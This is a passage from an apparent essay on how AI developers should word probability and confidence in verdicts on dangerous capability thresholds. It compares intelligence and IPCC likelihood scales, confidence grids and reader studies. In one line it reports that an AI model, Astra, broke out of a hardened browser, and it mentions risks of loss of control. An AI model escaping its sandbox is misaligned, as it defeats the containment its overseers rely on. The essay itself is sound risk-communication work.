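| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
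| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% |

The IPCC also allows the terms "extremely likely" (95 to 100 percent), "more likely than not" (above 50 percent) and "extremely unlikely" (0 to 5 percent).

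The IPCC's terms nest inside one another. "Likely" runs from 66 to 100 percent, so anything that is "very likely" is also "likely". The US terms divide the range into bands that meet only at their edges, so a 90 percent chance is only "very likely". The British bands don't overlap either, but they have gaps between them, so there is no British term for a chance of 22 percent or 50 percent.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model crosses a threshold at 60 percent. Under both the US directive and the British scale, crossing is "likely". On the IPCC's main scale, it is "about as likely as not", which sounds much less urgent. An IPCC author could also choose "more likely than not", since that term covers 60 percent too.

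The difference matters even more for a negative verdict. METR's "likely unable" would leave a 20 to 45 percent chance that Mythos 5 could do the work if it followed the US directive, and a chance between zero and about a third if it followed the IPCC. A board might reasonably release a model under one reading and hold it back under the other, so a report that uses "likely" has to name its scale.

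Nested terms suit evidence that limits a chance on only one side. A tester who can show that a chance is at least two in three, but not how much higher it is, can call it "likely" in the IPCC's sense. But a writer can also pick a weaker word than the evidence supports and still be correct. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers both a 30 percent chance and a 0.1 percent chance. In the US directive, "unlikely" means at least one chance in five, which would be alarming for a threshold about weapons worse than known ones. The separate bands seem the better choice for verdicts on thresholds, because a reader needs to know how high and how low the chance might be.

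### Are seven bands too many?

Some of the people who use these scales think they are too fine. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four. The analyst argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have served the customer. Only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited used the directive's framework. The British government, which shares some of this worry, has its analysts use words because a figure such as 55 percent would suggest too much precision for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data.

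Part of the complaint is overstated. The bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide, and only the two at the extremes are narrower than five. More importantly, when the wording is vague, each reader supplies a different number, as Kent's board members did. Marchio quotes a 2011 National Research Council report that advised the intelligence agencies to attach numeric probabilities to their forecasts whenever possible. The report warned that without them analysts could neither communicate their conclusions clearly nor check their accuracy over time.

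The objection is reasonable for AI verdicts, which often depend on a handful of experts. Three chemists who disagree can't determine whether a chance is 55 or 60 percent. But the developer can publish a range as wide as its uncertainty, such as "10 to 40 percent", even if that range spans several bands. Under the IPCC guidance, a stated range is preferable to the words in its table when there is enough information. A scale is useless if busy analysts ignore it, but a developer issues only a few major verdicts a year and can spend an afternoon on each.

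A fixed vocabulary can also cause disputes. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's calibrated language, describes a 2021 meeting at which governments approved a summary of climate science line by line. Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged wording that was not calibrated or that they could not tie to a number, which slowed the proceedings and cast doubt on the findings. German delegates, by contrast, asked why statements of fact needed a qualifier at all. The IPCC's guidance supports the German position where the evidence is overwhelming, since it lets authors state such findings as facts without a qualifier.

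The same goes for verdicts on AI. Astra broke out of a hardened browser, and putting "very likely" in front of that fact would only confuse people. Only the judgement that it could do the same to "many" systems needs a likelihood.

### International assessments of AI

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), one of the main international reports on AI, does not set out a common scale for developers in its summary or introduction. It describes likelihood in ordinary words. It states that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that AI-written code may speed up progress in a way that "increases the likelihood of loss of control". "May lead" could describe almost any chance above zero, and "increases the likelihood" gives neither the starting likelihood nor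 the size of the increase.

The panel does say where it cannot draw confident conclusions. For example, it calls the extent of the risk that non-state groups will use AI to make chemical or biological weapons poorly understood. A likelihood scale would not fix that, but a defined term for "we cannot estimate this" would let readers tell a gap in the evidence from a small risk. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which would be a good time to adopt a scale.

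The other large effort is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with more than 100 contributing experts and advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Here too numbers would help, because policymakers face a different problem if half the experts say 1 percent and half say 30 than if all of them say between 5 and 15.

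### Saying what the probability is about

A probability attached to a loose claim is still loose. ODNI's directive asks analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and a verdict on a threshold needs a little more than that. Here is how a developer might put it, with invented numbers:

> We put the chance that this model crosses the threshold at 10 to 20 percent, and the chance that it does not at 80 to 90 percent. These estimates are for the version we plan to release, with its safeguards removed, used by a well-funded team that has web search, biological design tools and the prompting methods known on 1 September.

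The version matters because a probability for one, such as Mythos 5.1 without refusal training, may be wrong for the released model.

The access conditions matter at least as much. The UN panel argues that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. That is right for residual risk, but for a capability threshold, a developer may want to know what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. The two probabilities can differ greatly, so confusing them can badly mislead a reader.

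The date makes clear whether an estimate is about today or about a future period. Kent's example was an estimate that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American spy plane "between now and November 1965". A released model may stay the same for a year while people discover better ways to use it. There might be a 10 percent chance that a team could do the dangerous thing with today's methods and a 25 percent chance that some team will be able to by next summer. A report that covers the months until the next one should give both figures.

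Giving both the chance that the model crosses the threshold and the chance that it falls short guards against biased framing. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest reporting both sides because a 10 percent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 percent chance of surviving. Kent did something similar for readers of his table, explaining that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four of happening. He also worried that calling an important event with a 30 percent chance "unlikely" would make it sound more remote than he intended. The words on the British scale can't give both sides without numbers, because if a model is "likely" to fall short, its chance of crossing is 25 to 45 percent, which covers all of "unlikely" and part of "realistic possibility".

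Verbs can also make the stated probability unclear. Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so on his table the "We now believe" in OpenAI's verdict on Astra would mean roughly 75 percent. In the box that later appeared in US estimates, phrases such as "we judge" only mark a statement as a judgement. OpenAI may well have meant something stronger than either. Kent noticed that "we believe it likely" could even be read as 75 percent of 75 percent, or about 56 percent. He used "likely" to express the odds and treated the verb as modesty. A developer can similarly keep the odds separate from the verb by putting a number after the claim. It can also follow the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which tell analysts to explain any probability wording that isn't on the yardstick.

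### When the developer does not know

The IPCC guidance rightly forbids using the middle of the scale to mean "we have no idea". "Roughly even chance" in the US directive means 45 to 55 percent, which is a fairly precise claim that needs evidence. An even chance would also be a strange guess for most thresholds. If the previous model fell well short and the new one is slightly better, the chance of crossing is probably well below half, even if the tests were poor.

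Kent wanted to reserve "possible", without modifiers such as "just" or "seriously", for important things whose odds nobody could estimate. US estimates later used "might" for the same purpose. Neither word works well with a general audience, which often hears both used in other senses. The former analyst's four-band scale even uses "possible" for 30 to 50 percent. A developer would do better to write "we cannot estimate this" and explain what is missing. Kent complained that convention did not allow intelligence analysts to write such a sentence. If the developer knows something but not much, a wide range such as 5 to 50 percent is more useful than no estimate or an unjustified 50 percent.

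In the US explanatory box, "cannot rule out" refers to an unlikely or remote event worth mentioning because its consequences would be serious. A reader with an intelligence background could therefore have taken OpenAI's August statement about Astra to mean that the chance was small, only weeks before OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level. OpenAI had never adopted that definition, so it had not misused the phrase, but including a percentage would have prevented the misunderstanding.

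### Small chances

All three scales were built for general use, and they are weakest at the low probabilities that matter most in verdicts on catastrophic risks. The lowest US band covers 1 to 5 percent, and the scale has no term for anything lower. The lowest British band runs from just above zero to about 5 percent. The IPCC scale does better, with "exceptionally unlikely" for chances up to 1 percent.

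This matters only if it would change what the reader does. Suppose that releasing a model with ordinary safeguards would cause an expected $2 billion of damage if the model crosses the threshold and none if it doesn't. Suppose also that delaying release to build better safeguards would cost $40 million and prevent all of that damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of crossing is above 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2 percent. At 1 percent, it would prevent an expected $20 million of damage, which is less than it costs. At 5 percent, it would prevent an expected $100 million. An American or British analyst would use the same word for both chances, even though they call for different decisions.

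Small chances also add up across releases. If a developer releases ten models, each with a 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold undetected, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. With a 5 percent chance each, it is about 40 percent. These figures assume that the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a company that misjudges one model may misjudge the next in the same way. This makes it less likely that at least one model crosses undetected, but it also means that several verdicts could be wrong at once.

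Climate scientists have had trouble reporting unlikely outcomes. The IPCC's fourth assessment noted that its projections left out the rapid collapse of polar ice sheets, although that possibility mattered a great deal to anyone planning sea defences. *Uncertainty* points out that levees built for middling projections of sea-level rise are very different from those built for high ones. The 2010 guidance then encouraged authors to report on unlikely but severe outcomes, with numbers where they could.

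Often nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance using red-team ratings and a few trials. In that case the developer should give the highest figure it cannot exclude, for example "below 5 percent, but we can't support a lower limit", and the board should decide as though the chance were 5 percent. If the developer thinks the chance is below 1 percent and wants to save money on that basis, it should have to show evidence for the lower figure.

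## Stating how good the evidence is

The report also has to describe the evidence behind a likelihood, because a developer could arrive at 10 to 20 percent after a year of trials or after an afternoon consulting three chemists. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts describe their evidence with a scale called confidence, but readers, and sometimes the writers themselves, have confused it with likelihood.

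### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The rating is generally highest when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid, and a finding's place in it determines what the authors may report.

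| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | Confidence, if possible | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| Low agreement | The two ratings only | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

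Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It rises with both ratings, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could give different levels to findings in the same cell. Authors should use "low" and "very low" only for matters of major concern, and should explain why they are reporting such a finding.

*The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011) uses "agreement" to mean consensus across the scientific community, not just among a chapter's authors. Agreement also differs from consistency, because evidence can be consistent and still be poor. For example, a model might do well on ten multiple-choice biology tests while most biologists doubt that such tests reveal much about laboratory work.

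This definition of agreement is hard to apply to AI, since most of the scientific community has never used the model without its safeguards. A developer can only rate agreement among those who have, such as its own assessors, its red teamers and a few outside testers. Some of them will have read each other's conclusions. The 2010 guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each member write down an assessment before the discussion. That seems essential in a group of six or seven, because one persuasive colleague could otherwise produce "high agreement" in a single meeting.

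### When the evidence supports a likelihood

The guidance also has six criteria, A to F, for deciding how precise a statement the evidence can support. The examples in the last column are invented.

| | What the authors know | What they report | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement ratings, without a confidence level | Nobody knows how to measure help with hands-on laboratory skill |
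| B | The direction but not the size | Confidence if possible | The model helps novices, by an unknown amount |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, including in any crucial assumptions | The model makes planning about ten times faster |
| D | A range | Likelihood of the range if possible, otherwise confidence | The model saves experts 30 to 60 percent of their time |
| E | The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood | The chance that the model crosses the threshold is 10 to 20 percent |
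| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles | A formal survey of experts gives a spread of estimates |

A verdict on a threshold is yes or no, so a likelihood for it falls under criterion E of the guidance. Under that criterion, confidence should be high or very high, and authors can then leave the confidence level unstated. Few verdicts on the hardest thresholds would qualify. Anthropic was less confident in its verdict on Mythos Preview and automated research than in any earlier verdict, and a strict reading of criterion E might have kept the company from attaching a number.

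Mastrandrea and colleagues (2011) allow an exception under which IPCC authors may sometimes give a probability with less than high confidence, provided that they also state the confidence level. AI developers should use this exception routinely, because a board has to decide about a release within weeks, whereas an IPCC author who can't support a number can leave the question to the next assessment, about seven years later.

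The guidance warns against reading confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean an 80 percent chance of being right. Earlier IPCC guidance contributed to this confusion by attaching odds such as "about 8 out of 10" to confidence levels. Confidence in this sense also differs from statistical confidence. A 95 percent confidence interval around the result of an uplift trial accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for the possibility that the trial tested the wrong task.

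### Confidence in US intelligence

ODNI's directive requires US intelligence analysts to explain both a judgement's likelihood and their confidence in its basis. That confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. They should name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps, and where appropriate the signs that would change how uncertain they are. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

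IPCC reports sometimes attach a confidence level to a probability. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes an example about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the IPCC called it "very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)". Readers have to work out whether "medium confidence" applies to the warming or to the "very unlikely".

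A 2019 National Intelligence University study, later released by ODNI (2024), traces the long confusion that led to the American rule. Explicit confidence levels were rare before 2000. They became more common over the next few years, including in the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, but without clear definitions. The first version of the directive, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels either. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about how to choose between them. All gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them.

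So two agencies could read the same files, reach the same conclusion and report different confidence levels. One might say "high" because the sources were good, and the other "moderate" because the question was hard. Many products seem to have ended up at "moderate" by default. Senior readers also struggled with sentences that combined the two scales. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts on some of the most important products to keep the scales separate. The 2015 directive made this a general rule but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low", and the study found that confusion continued.

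AI developers are roughly where the agencies were in 2007. They often express confidence but seldom define it. When Anthropic wrote that it held its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", it could have meant that the verdict had a one in five chance of being wrong, that the evidence was thin, or both.

The university's study also shows that the likelihood and confidence scales are not fully independent. In its example, analysts can sensibly write that an imaginary country, Sylvania, will probably invade its neighbour tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this judgement. It would be nonsense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence, because near-certainty needs strong evidence. A developer who reports that a model "almost certainly" falls short of a threshold but admits that the evidence is poor has likewise either understated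 the evidence or overstated the likelihood.

### "Low confidence" and the origin of COVID-19

The best-known public use of these terms is in assessments of the origin of COVID-19. In 2021, four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident, and others did not choose between the two explanations. The Department of Energy in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025 changed their assessments to favor a laboratory origin, both with low confidence.

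Many headlines about the later judgements gave the conclusion but left out the confidence level, so a weak preference looked like a finding. The opposite mistake is to read "low confidence that it came from a laboratory" as "it probably didn't". If "low confidence" meant a 30 percent chance, each agency would have been contradicting its own conclusion. Those that favoured a natural origin, for example, would have been saying that a laboratory origin was more likely.

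"Low confidence" meant that the information was scant, fragmented or open to several readings. Agencies with such evidence could easily lean in different directions, and a modest new piece of evidence could change their minds. The agencies made their judgments harder to interpret by attaching "low confidence" to a claim about what was "most likely", and the CIA did much the same with "more likely". The directive's rule was meant to prevent this mixing of confidence with likelihood.

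A sentence such as "we have low confidence that the model does not cross the threshold" can lead to the same mistake. Many readers would conclude that the model probably does cross it, even though the developer may think the chance is one in ten. It is safer to give the likelihood in one sentence and the quality of the evidence in the next: "We put the chance that the model crosses the threshold at 5 to 20 percent. The evidence for this estimate is weak, because we have run only one small trial."

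### Do the two scales measure different things?

Dethier notes that researchers have thoroughly documented that IPCC authors use the terms "confidence" and "likelihood" in different ways and that both scientists and readers find them confusing. To some authors, "very high confidence" and "very likely" express about the same degree of trust, and the choice between them depends on whether the evidence is qualitative or quantitative. Others treat a likelihood as the output of a statistical model, and confidence as their own opinion of whether to believe it.

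The mix of calibrated terms also changes between the chapters and the summary. In the summaries for policymakers of three special reports from 2018 and 2019, confidence levels made up between 79 and 98.5 percent of these terms. Ratings of evidence and agreement were fairly common in the chapters, as were findings with low certainty, but both almost disappeared from the summaries. Authors defended this by saying that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew.

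Part of the inconsistency is understandable, because hundreds of volunteers from different fields write these reports, often in the evenings and at weekends. A developer with a single assessment team can agree on its definitions before testing begins. The argument for leaving weak findings out of the summary does not apply to AI. Whether a model can help to make a novel weapon is a matter of major concern, so a verdict on it belongs in the summary even when confidence is low.

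A deeper problem is that the likelihoods come from different kinds of statistics. Dethier describes how the IPCC used three studies to estimate the warming humans had caused by 2010–2019. Their ranges were 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. One study used Bayesian methods, in which the range has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value, given the evidence and the starting assumptions. Another used classical methods, in which 90 percent is how often ranges calculated the same way would contain the true value in the long run. The IPCC took the narrowest range that covered all three, in tenths of a degree, and called that range, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely".

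"Likely" means only a probability of 66 percent or more, although each study had reported a 90 percent range. The IPCC had, in effect, lowered the likelihood out of caution about the studies, but a reader would not see that. Anthropic did something similar when it raised its risk rating for misalignment because it had become less certain. Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how well a claim fits the evidence according to some method. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by stating how it got its number, for instance that it asked eight assessors and took the middle half of their answers.

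Katharine Mach, who helped write the 2010 guidance, later proposed with colleagues to abolish the confidence scale. That would be simpler, but readers could miss improvements in the evidence that don't change the estimate. The IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5°C, in 1990 and in 2013. Readers who saw only the numbers might have thought that scientists had learned nothing in 23 years, when they had far more evidence for that range.

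### Trading precision for confidence

The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed connecting the scales by applying confidence to the likelihood estimate rather than directly to the event. Authors can then gain confidence by widening the estimate. For example, authors might say with medium confidence that the chance of an outcome is below 10 percent, and with high confidence that it is below 33 percent. These statements are compatible because the second allows a wider range.

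To produce such statements, authors would sort the probability distributions they consider possible into tiers of plausibility. Suppose, to simplify, that a developer has five estimates of the chance that its model crosses a threshold. It finds 12 and 18 percent the most plausible, and 5, 25 and 35 percent somewhat less plausible. It would report 12 to 18 percent with medium confidence and, after adding the second tier, 5 to 35 percent with high confidence. The range never narrows as confidence rises, because each level includes all the estimates from the level below.

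*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical reply, argues that the IPCC could not put this into practice coherently. If the estimates come from separate studies, each rests on only part of the evidence, so none of them is anyone's considered belief, and a range built from them has no clear meaning as a probability. The IPCC should instead combine the evidence first. If every estimate already rests on all the evidence, it is unclear why some should earn more confidence than others. Nobody has a principled way to rank such estimates, and for most climate variables nobody has produced them.

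The objection about partial evidence applies to AI. A benchmark might suggest a 40 percent chance that a model crosses a threshold, while red teaming suggests 5 percent. Reporting "5 to 40 percent" would treat these figures as two informed opinions, when each reflects only part of the evidence. An assessor who had seen both results might settle on 8 percent, because red teaming is more direct evidence of whether the model crosses the threshold.

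A developer can avoid this by giving every assessor all of the evidence before asking for a number. The ranking problem remains, but I don't think developers need to solve it. They can borrow the more modest idea that a wide range deserves more confidence than a narrow one, and explain in words what the wider range allows for. For example, a developer might give 12 to 18 percent on the assumption that elicitation worked well, and 5 to 35 percent without that assumption.

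### Newer guidance

Work on the IPCC's seventh assessment began under the same guidance. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), prepared for two IPCC workshops that February, still cites the 2010 note as the source for confidence statements. The IPCC has not endorsed the paper. The IPCC (2026) said the workshops would provide guidance for the next assessment's authors, so changes may follow.

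One candidate comes from medicine. Skea and colleagues describe GRADE, a system for judging how certain a body of evidence is, as complementary to the IPCC's approach. It looks for five kinds of weakness, all of which have counterparts in AI testing:

- risk of bias, as when the tested version of a model is weaker than the released one;
- inconsistency, as when a benchmark and a panel of experts point in opposite directions;
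- indirectness, because safe substitute tasks stand in for real weapons work;
- imprecision, as with a panel of three chemists;
- publication bias, if the developer chooses which results to release.

A developer could use this as a checklist before rating its evidence. Of the items on it, indirectness would probably most weaken the evidence on biological thresholds, and running the same substitute test on more people would not fix that.

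Miersch, Lamb and colleagues make a related proposal in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. They complain that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat, and they want authors to base the statements on systematic reviews where these exist. Michael Mastrandrea, lead author on the 2010 guidance, is one of the group. New AI models rarely have enough studies to review systematically, but a developer can still publish its criteria for each rating so outsiders can apply them to the same results.

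### Strength of knowledge

Risk scientists, who study how to assess and communicate risk, reach a similar position through different reasoning. Many treat a probability as an assessor's degree of belief, given what the assessor knows, and ask for a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. They recommend describing the data, methods and assumptions behind an estimate, then rating the knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. In the evaluations of hiring tools they reviewed, 75 percent of results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

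They separate the strength of the knowledge from the quality of the assessment. A careful team with little data may have to report weak knowledge, but its work can still be better than that of a team that has plenty of data but hides its assumptions. This distinction should make it easier for developers to report weak knowledge about a new kind of threat, since doing so doesn't imply that their testing was sloppy.

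"Weak knowledge" is also harder to mistake for doubt about the claim itself than "low confidence" is, because it plainly describes the evidence.

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which more information can reduce, from random variation, which it cannot remove. A board needs to know how much of the uncertainty it could reduce. It can wait for the results of an unfinished trial, but waiting will achieve little if the evidence is weak because no ethical experiment could test the dangerous step.

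### Filling in the grid for a verdict

Suppose a developer is assessing a model against a threshold like CB-2, which a model crosses only if it can replace a rare specialist throughout the process of making a novel weapon. The developer has three automated tests of virology knowledge, ratings from twelve red teamers, and a planning trial with six teams, but no laboratory trial. It breaks the verdict into four findings and places each in the IPCC's grid.

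| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | | | The model knows as much virology as a specialist |
| Medium agreement | The model plans experiments as well as a specialist | The model lacks a specialist's ability to find new approaches | |
| Low agreement | The model could not rescue a failing laboratory experiment | | |

The finding about knowledge gets very high confidence, and the developer could state it as a plain fact. The red teamers mostly agree that the model lacks new ideas, but three dissent, so that finding gets medium confidence. The planning trial was small and its graders were divided, which suggests low confidence. Nobody has tested whether the model could rescue a failing experiment, and the experts disagree about it, so the developer gives only the two ratings.

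Averaging these would be a mistake because the threshold requires the model to replace the specialist at every stage, so one real shortfall is enough for a negative verdict. The model's lack of new ideas can therefore give the developer at least medium confidence that the model falls short, even though the developer knows almost nothing about the laboratory stage. This reasoning holds only if the job requires new ideas. If a team could succeed with a modified version of a published method, the verdict would lose its main support. The report should state that assumption next to the confidence level.

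By contrast, to conclude that the model crosses the threshold, the developer would need evidence that it can complete every stage. That verdict would be no stronger than the weakest part of the evidence.

### The same likelihood, different decisions

Confidence is worth reporting only if it can change what someone does. Here is a case, with invented numbers, in which it should.

A board is considering two models, Heron and Plover. The developer estimates that each has a 15 percent chance of crossing a threshold. If a model crosses it and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards, the expected damage is $1 billion. Better safeguards would prevent all the damage and cost $100 million. They are worth building if the chance of crossing is above 10 percent.

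The evidence on Heron is strong because there were several large trials and an outside tester reproduced the main results. The delay from another trial would cost $10 million, and the trial would probably move the estimate to somewhere between 13 and 17 percent. The board would build the safeguards at any estimate in that range, so it should skip the trial and start building now.

The evidence on Plover is weak, since the developer has run only automated tests and a short round of red teaming. A trial would again cost $10 million. The developer thinks the trial has an 80 percent chance of lowering the estimate to 5 percent and a 20 percent chance of raising it to 55 percent. (These average to the present estimate of 15 percent, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 55 = 15.) If the estimate fell, the board would release the model with ordinary safeguards and accept an expected $50 million of damage. If it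 rose, the board would build the better safeguards for $100 million. The expected cost of waiting for the trial is 10 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = $70 million, compared with $100 million for building the safeguards at once. The board should hold Plover back until it has the result.

A board that saw only "15 percent" twice would have treated the models alike and wasted money on one of them.

The difference depends on a useful trial of Plover being available. Without one, the expected costs would be the same for both models, and a board that simply minimised them would build the safeguards for both. But confidence could still matter, because evidence this weak may not justify a figure as exact as 15 percent. If it supports only a range of 5 to 40 percent for Plover, the expected damage with ordinary safeguards is anywhere from $50 million to $400 million, and the $100 million cost of better ones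 falls inside that range. Decision theorists have no standard rule for such cases, so the board has to choose how cautious to be. For a threshold about catastrophic weapons, I would build the safeguards and reconsider them if someone found a way to run a better test.

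## Choosing words, numbers or both

A developer that estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that its model crosses a threshold can report that range, the phrase "very unlikely" from the US intelligence scale, or both. Psychologists have tested all three options, mostly on sentences from climate and intelligence reports. Readers interpret the writer's meaning much more accurately when the sentence includes the number, and adding a verbal phrase to the number seems to help little. None of these experiments used an AI risk report, so a developer has to judge how well each finding applies to one.

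### Numbers in the sentence

The largest experiment tested the IPCC's scale. Budescu's team collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Each person read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability that the writers had in mind. One group could look up the IPCC's definitions in a table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

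When readers had the table, 27 percent of their estimates fell within the IPCC's range for the term, compared with 40 percent when the sentence itself included the numbers. The benefit was greatest for "very likely" and "very unlikely", where Fordham University reported that the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings.

Even 40 percent is low, and the IPCC's overlapping ranges may be part of the reason. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. The participants were 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. They read eight statements from US intelligence reports, including one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Best estimates fell within the official range 59 percent of the time among people who saw only the words, 64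 percent among those who could open a table of definitions, 65 percent among those who could hover over the word to see its range, and 82 percent among those who saw the range in brackets after the word.

A stricter measure was the overlap between the whole range a reader had in mind and the official one. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent and the scale defines it as 5 to 20 percent, the ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone, about 40 percent with the table or the hover text, and 66 percent with the brackets.

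Neither experiment had a group that saw only numbers. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) included one. Its 1,202 Canadian and American participants saw NATO's five-term scale, then a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), a word with its numerical range, or the range alone. Numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together.

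The table below gives the share of best estimates that fell within the official range.

| Experiment | Scale | Words alone | Words, with a table of definitions | Words and numbers | Numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu, 17 languages | IPCC | Not tested | 27% | 40% | Not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | US Directive 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% | Not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | Not tested | 40% | 69% | 69% |

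The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because a wide band is easier to hit than a narrow one. But in each row, putting numbers in the sentence scored at least 13 percentage points higher than providing a table. The first experiment in this line of research, by Budescu, Broomell and Por in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, also found that numbers in the sentence worked better than access to a table, which is the best-supported finding on the subject.

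One reason a table helps so little is that many people don't look at it. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, fewer than half of those who could open the table did, and those who did typically opened it for two of the eight statements. But Mandel and Irwin showed everyone the scale just before the forecast, and even people who chose to check it again did worse with words than others did with numbers. A developer that defines "unlikely" in an appendix should expect most readers to use their own definition.

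### Which way readers get the words wrong

In all 25 samples that Budescu describes, readers took the IPCC's terms to mean something closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Other experiments had the same result for the most extreme terms, but the evidence on milder terms is mixed. In one of the team's early studies, the average reader took "likely" to mean 54 percent and "unlikely" to mean 44 percent, so the two words meant almost the same thing. The people who read the US intelligence statements put the same two words at 73 and 29 percent, slightly further from 50 percent than the midpoints of the official ranges.

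Average answers fall closer to the middle partly because some people answer "50 percent" when they don't know. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 37 percent of those who saw only a word gave an answer between 49 and 51, compared with 9 percent of those who saw a word and a range and 6 percent of those who saw only a range. About one in nine of the word group answered 50 and gave no range around it, as if they could not turn the word into a number. They were no worse at arithmetic than the others. Once the researchers left out everyone who had answered about 50, the typical readings of "likely" and "unlikely" fell within NATO's bands. An average near 50 can therefore combine answers from a majority who roughly understood the word and a minority who took nothing from it, and a developer can't tell which kind of reader is on its board.

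Readers also disagree more about negative words than positive ones. Among Wintle and colleagues' participants, estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with about 13 points for "likely" and "very likely". This is unfortunate for verdicts on thresholds, because the developer usually wants to report that a crossing is unlikely.

The severity of an outcome also seems to affect how readers interpret probability words. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research that found this effect, including a study that asked whether "rarely" means the same for headaches as for blindness. Mandel and Irwin found no difference between forecasts that half the civilians would survive and forecasts that half would die, but both describe the same outcome, so the comparison doesn't test severity. The effect is probably real, and a number leaves less room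 for it than a word does, but it is hard to know how large it would be for a word used about a biological weapon.

Training may not solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters learn to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, but that their interpretations vary as much as anyone else's when the context changes. A developer's biologists and executives could therefore agree on the word "unlikely" and still mean different things by it, as Kent's board did with "a serious possibility".

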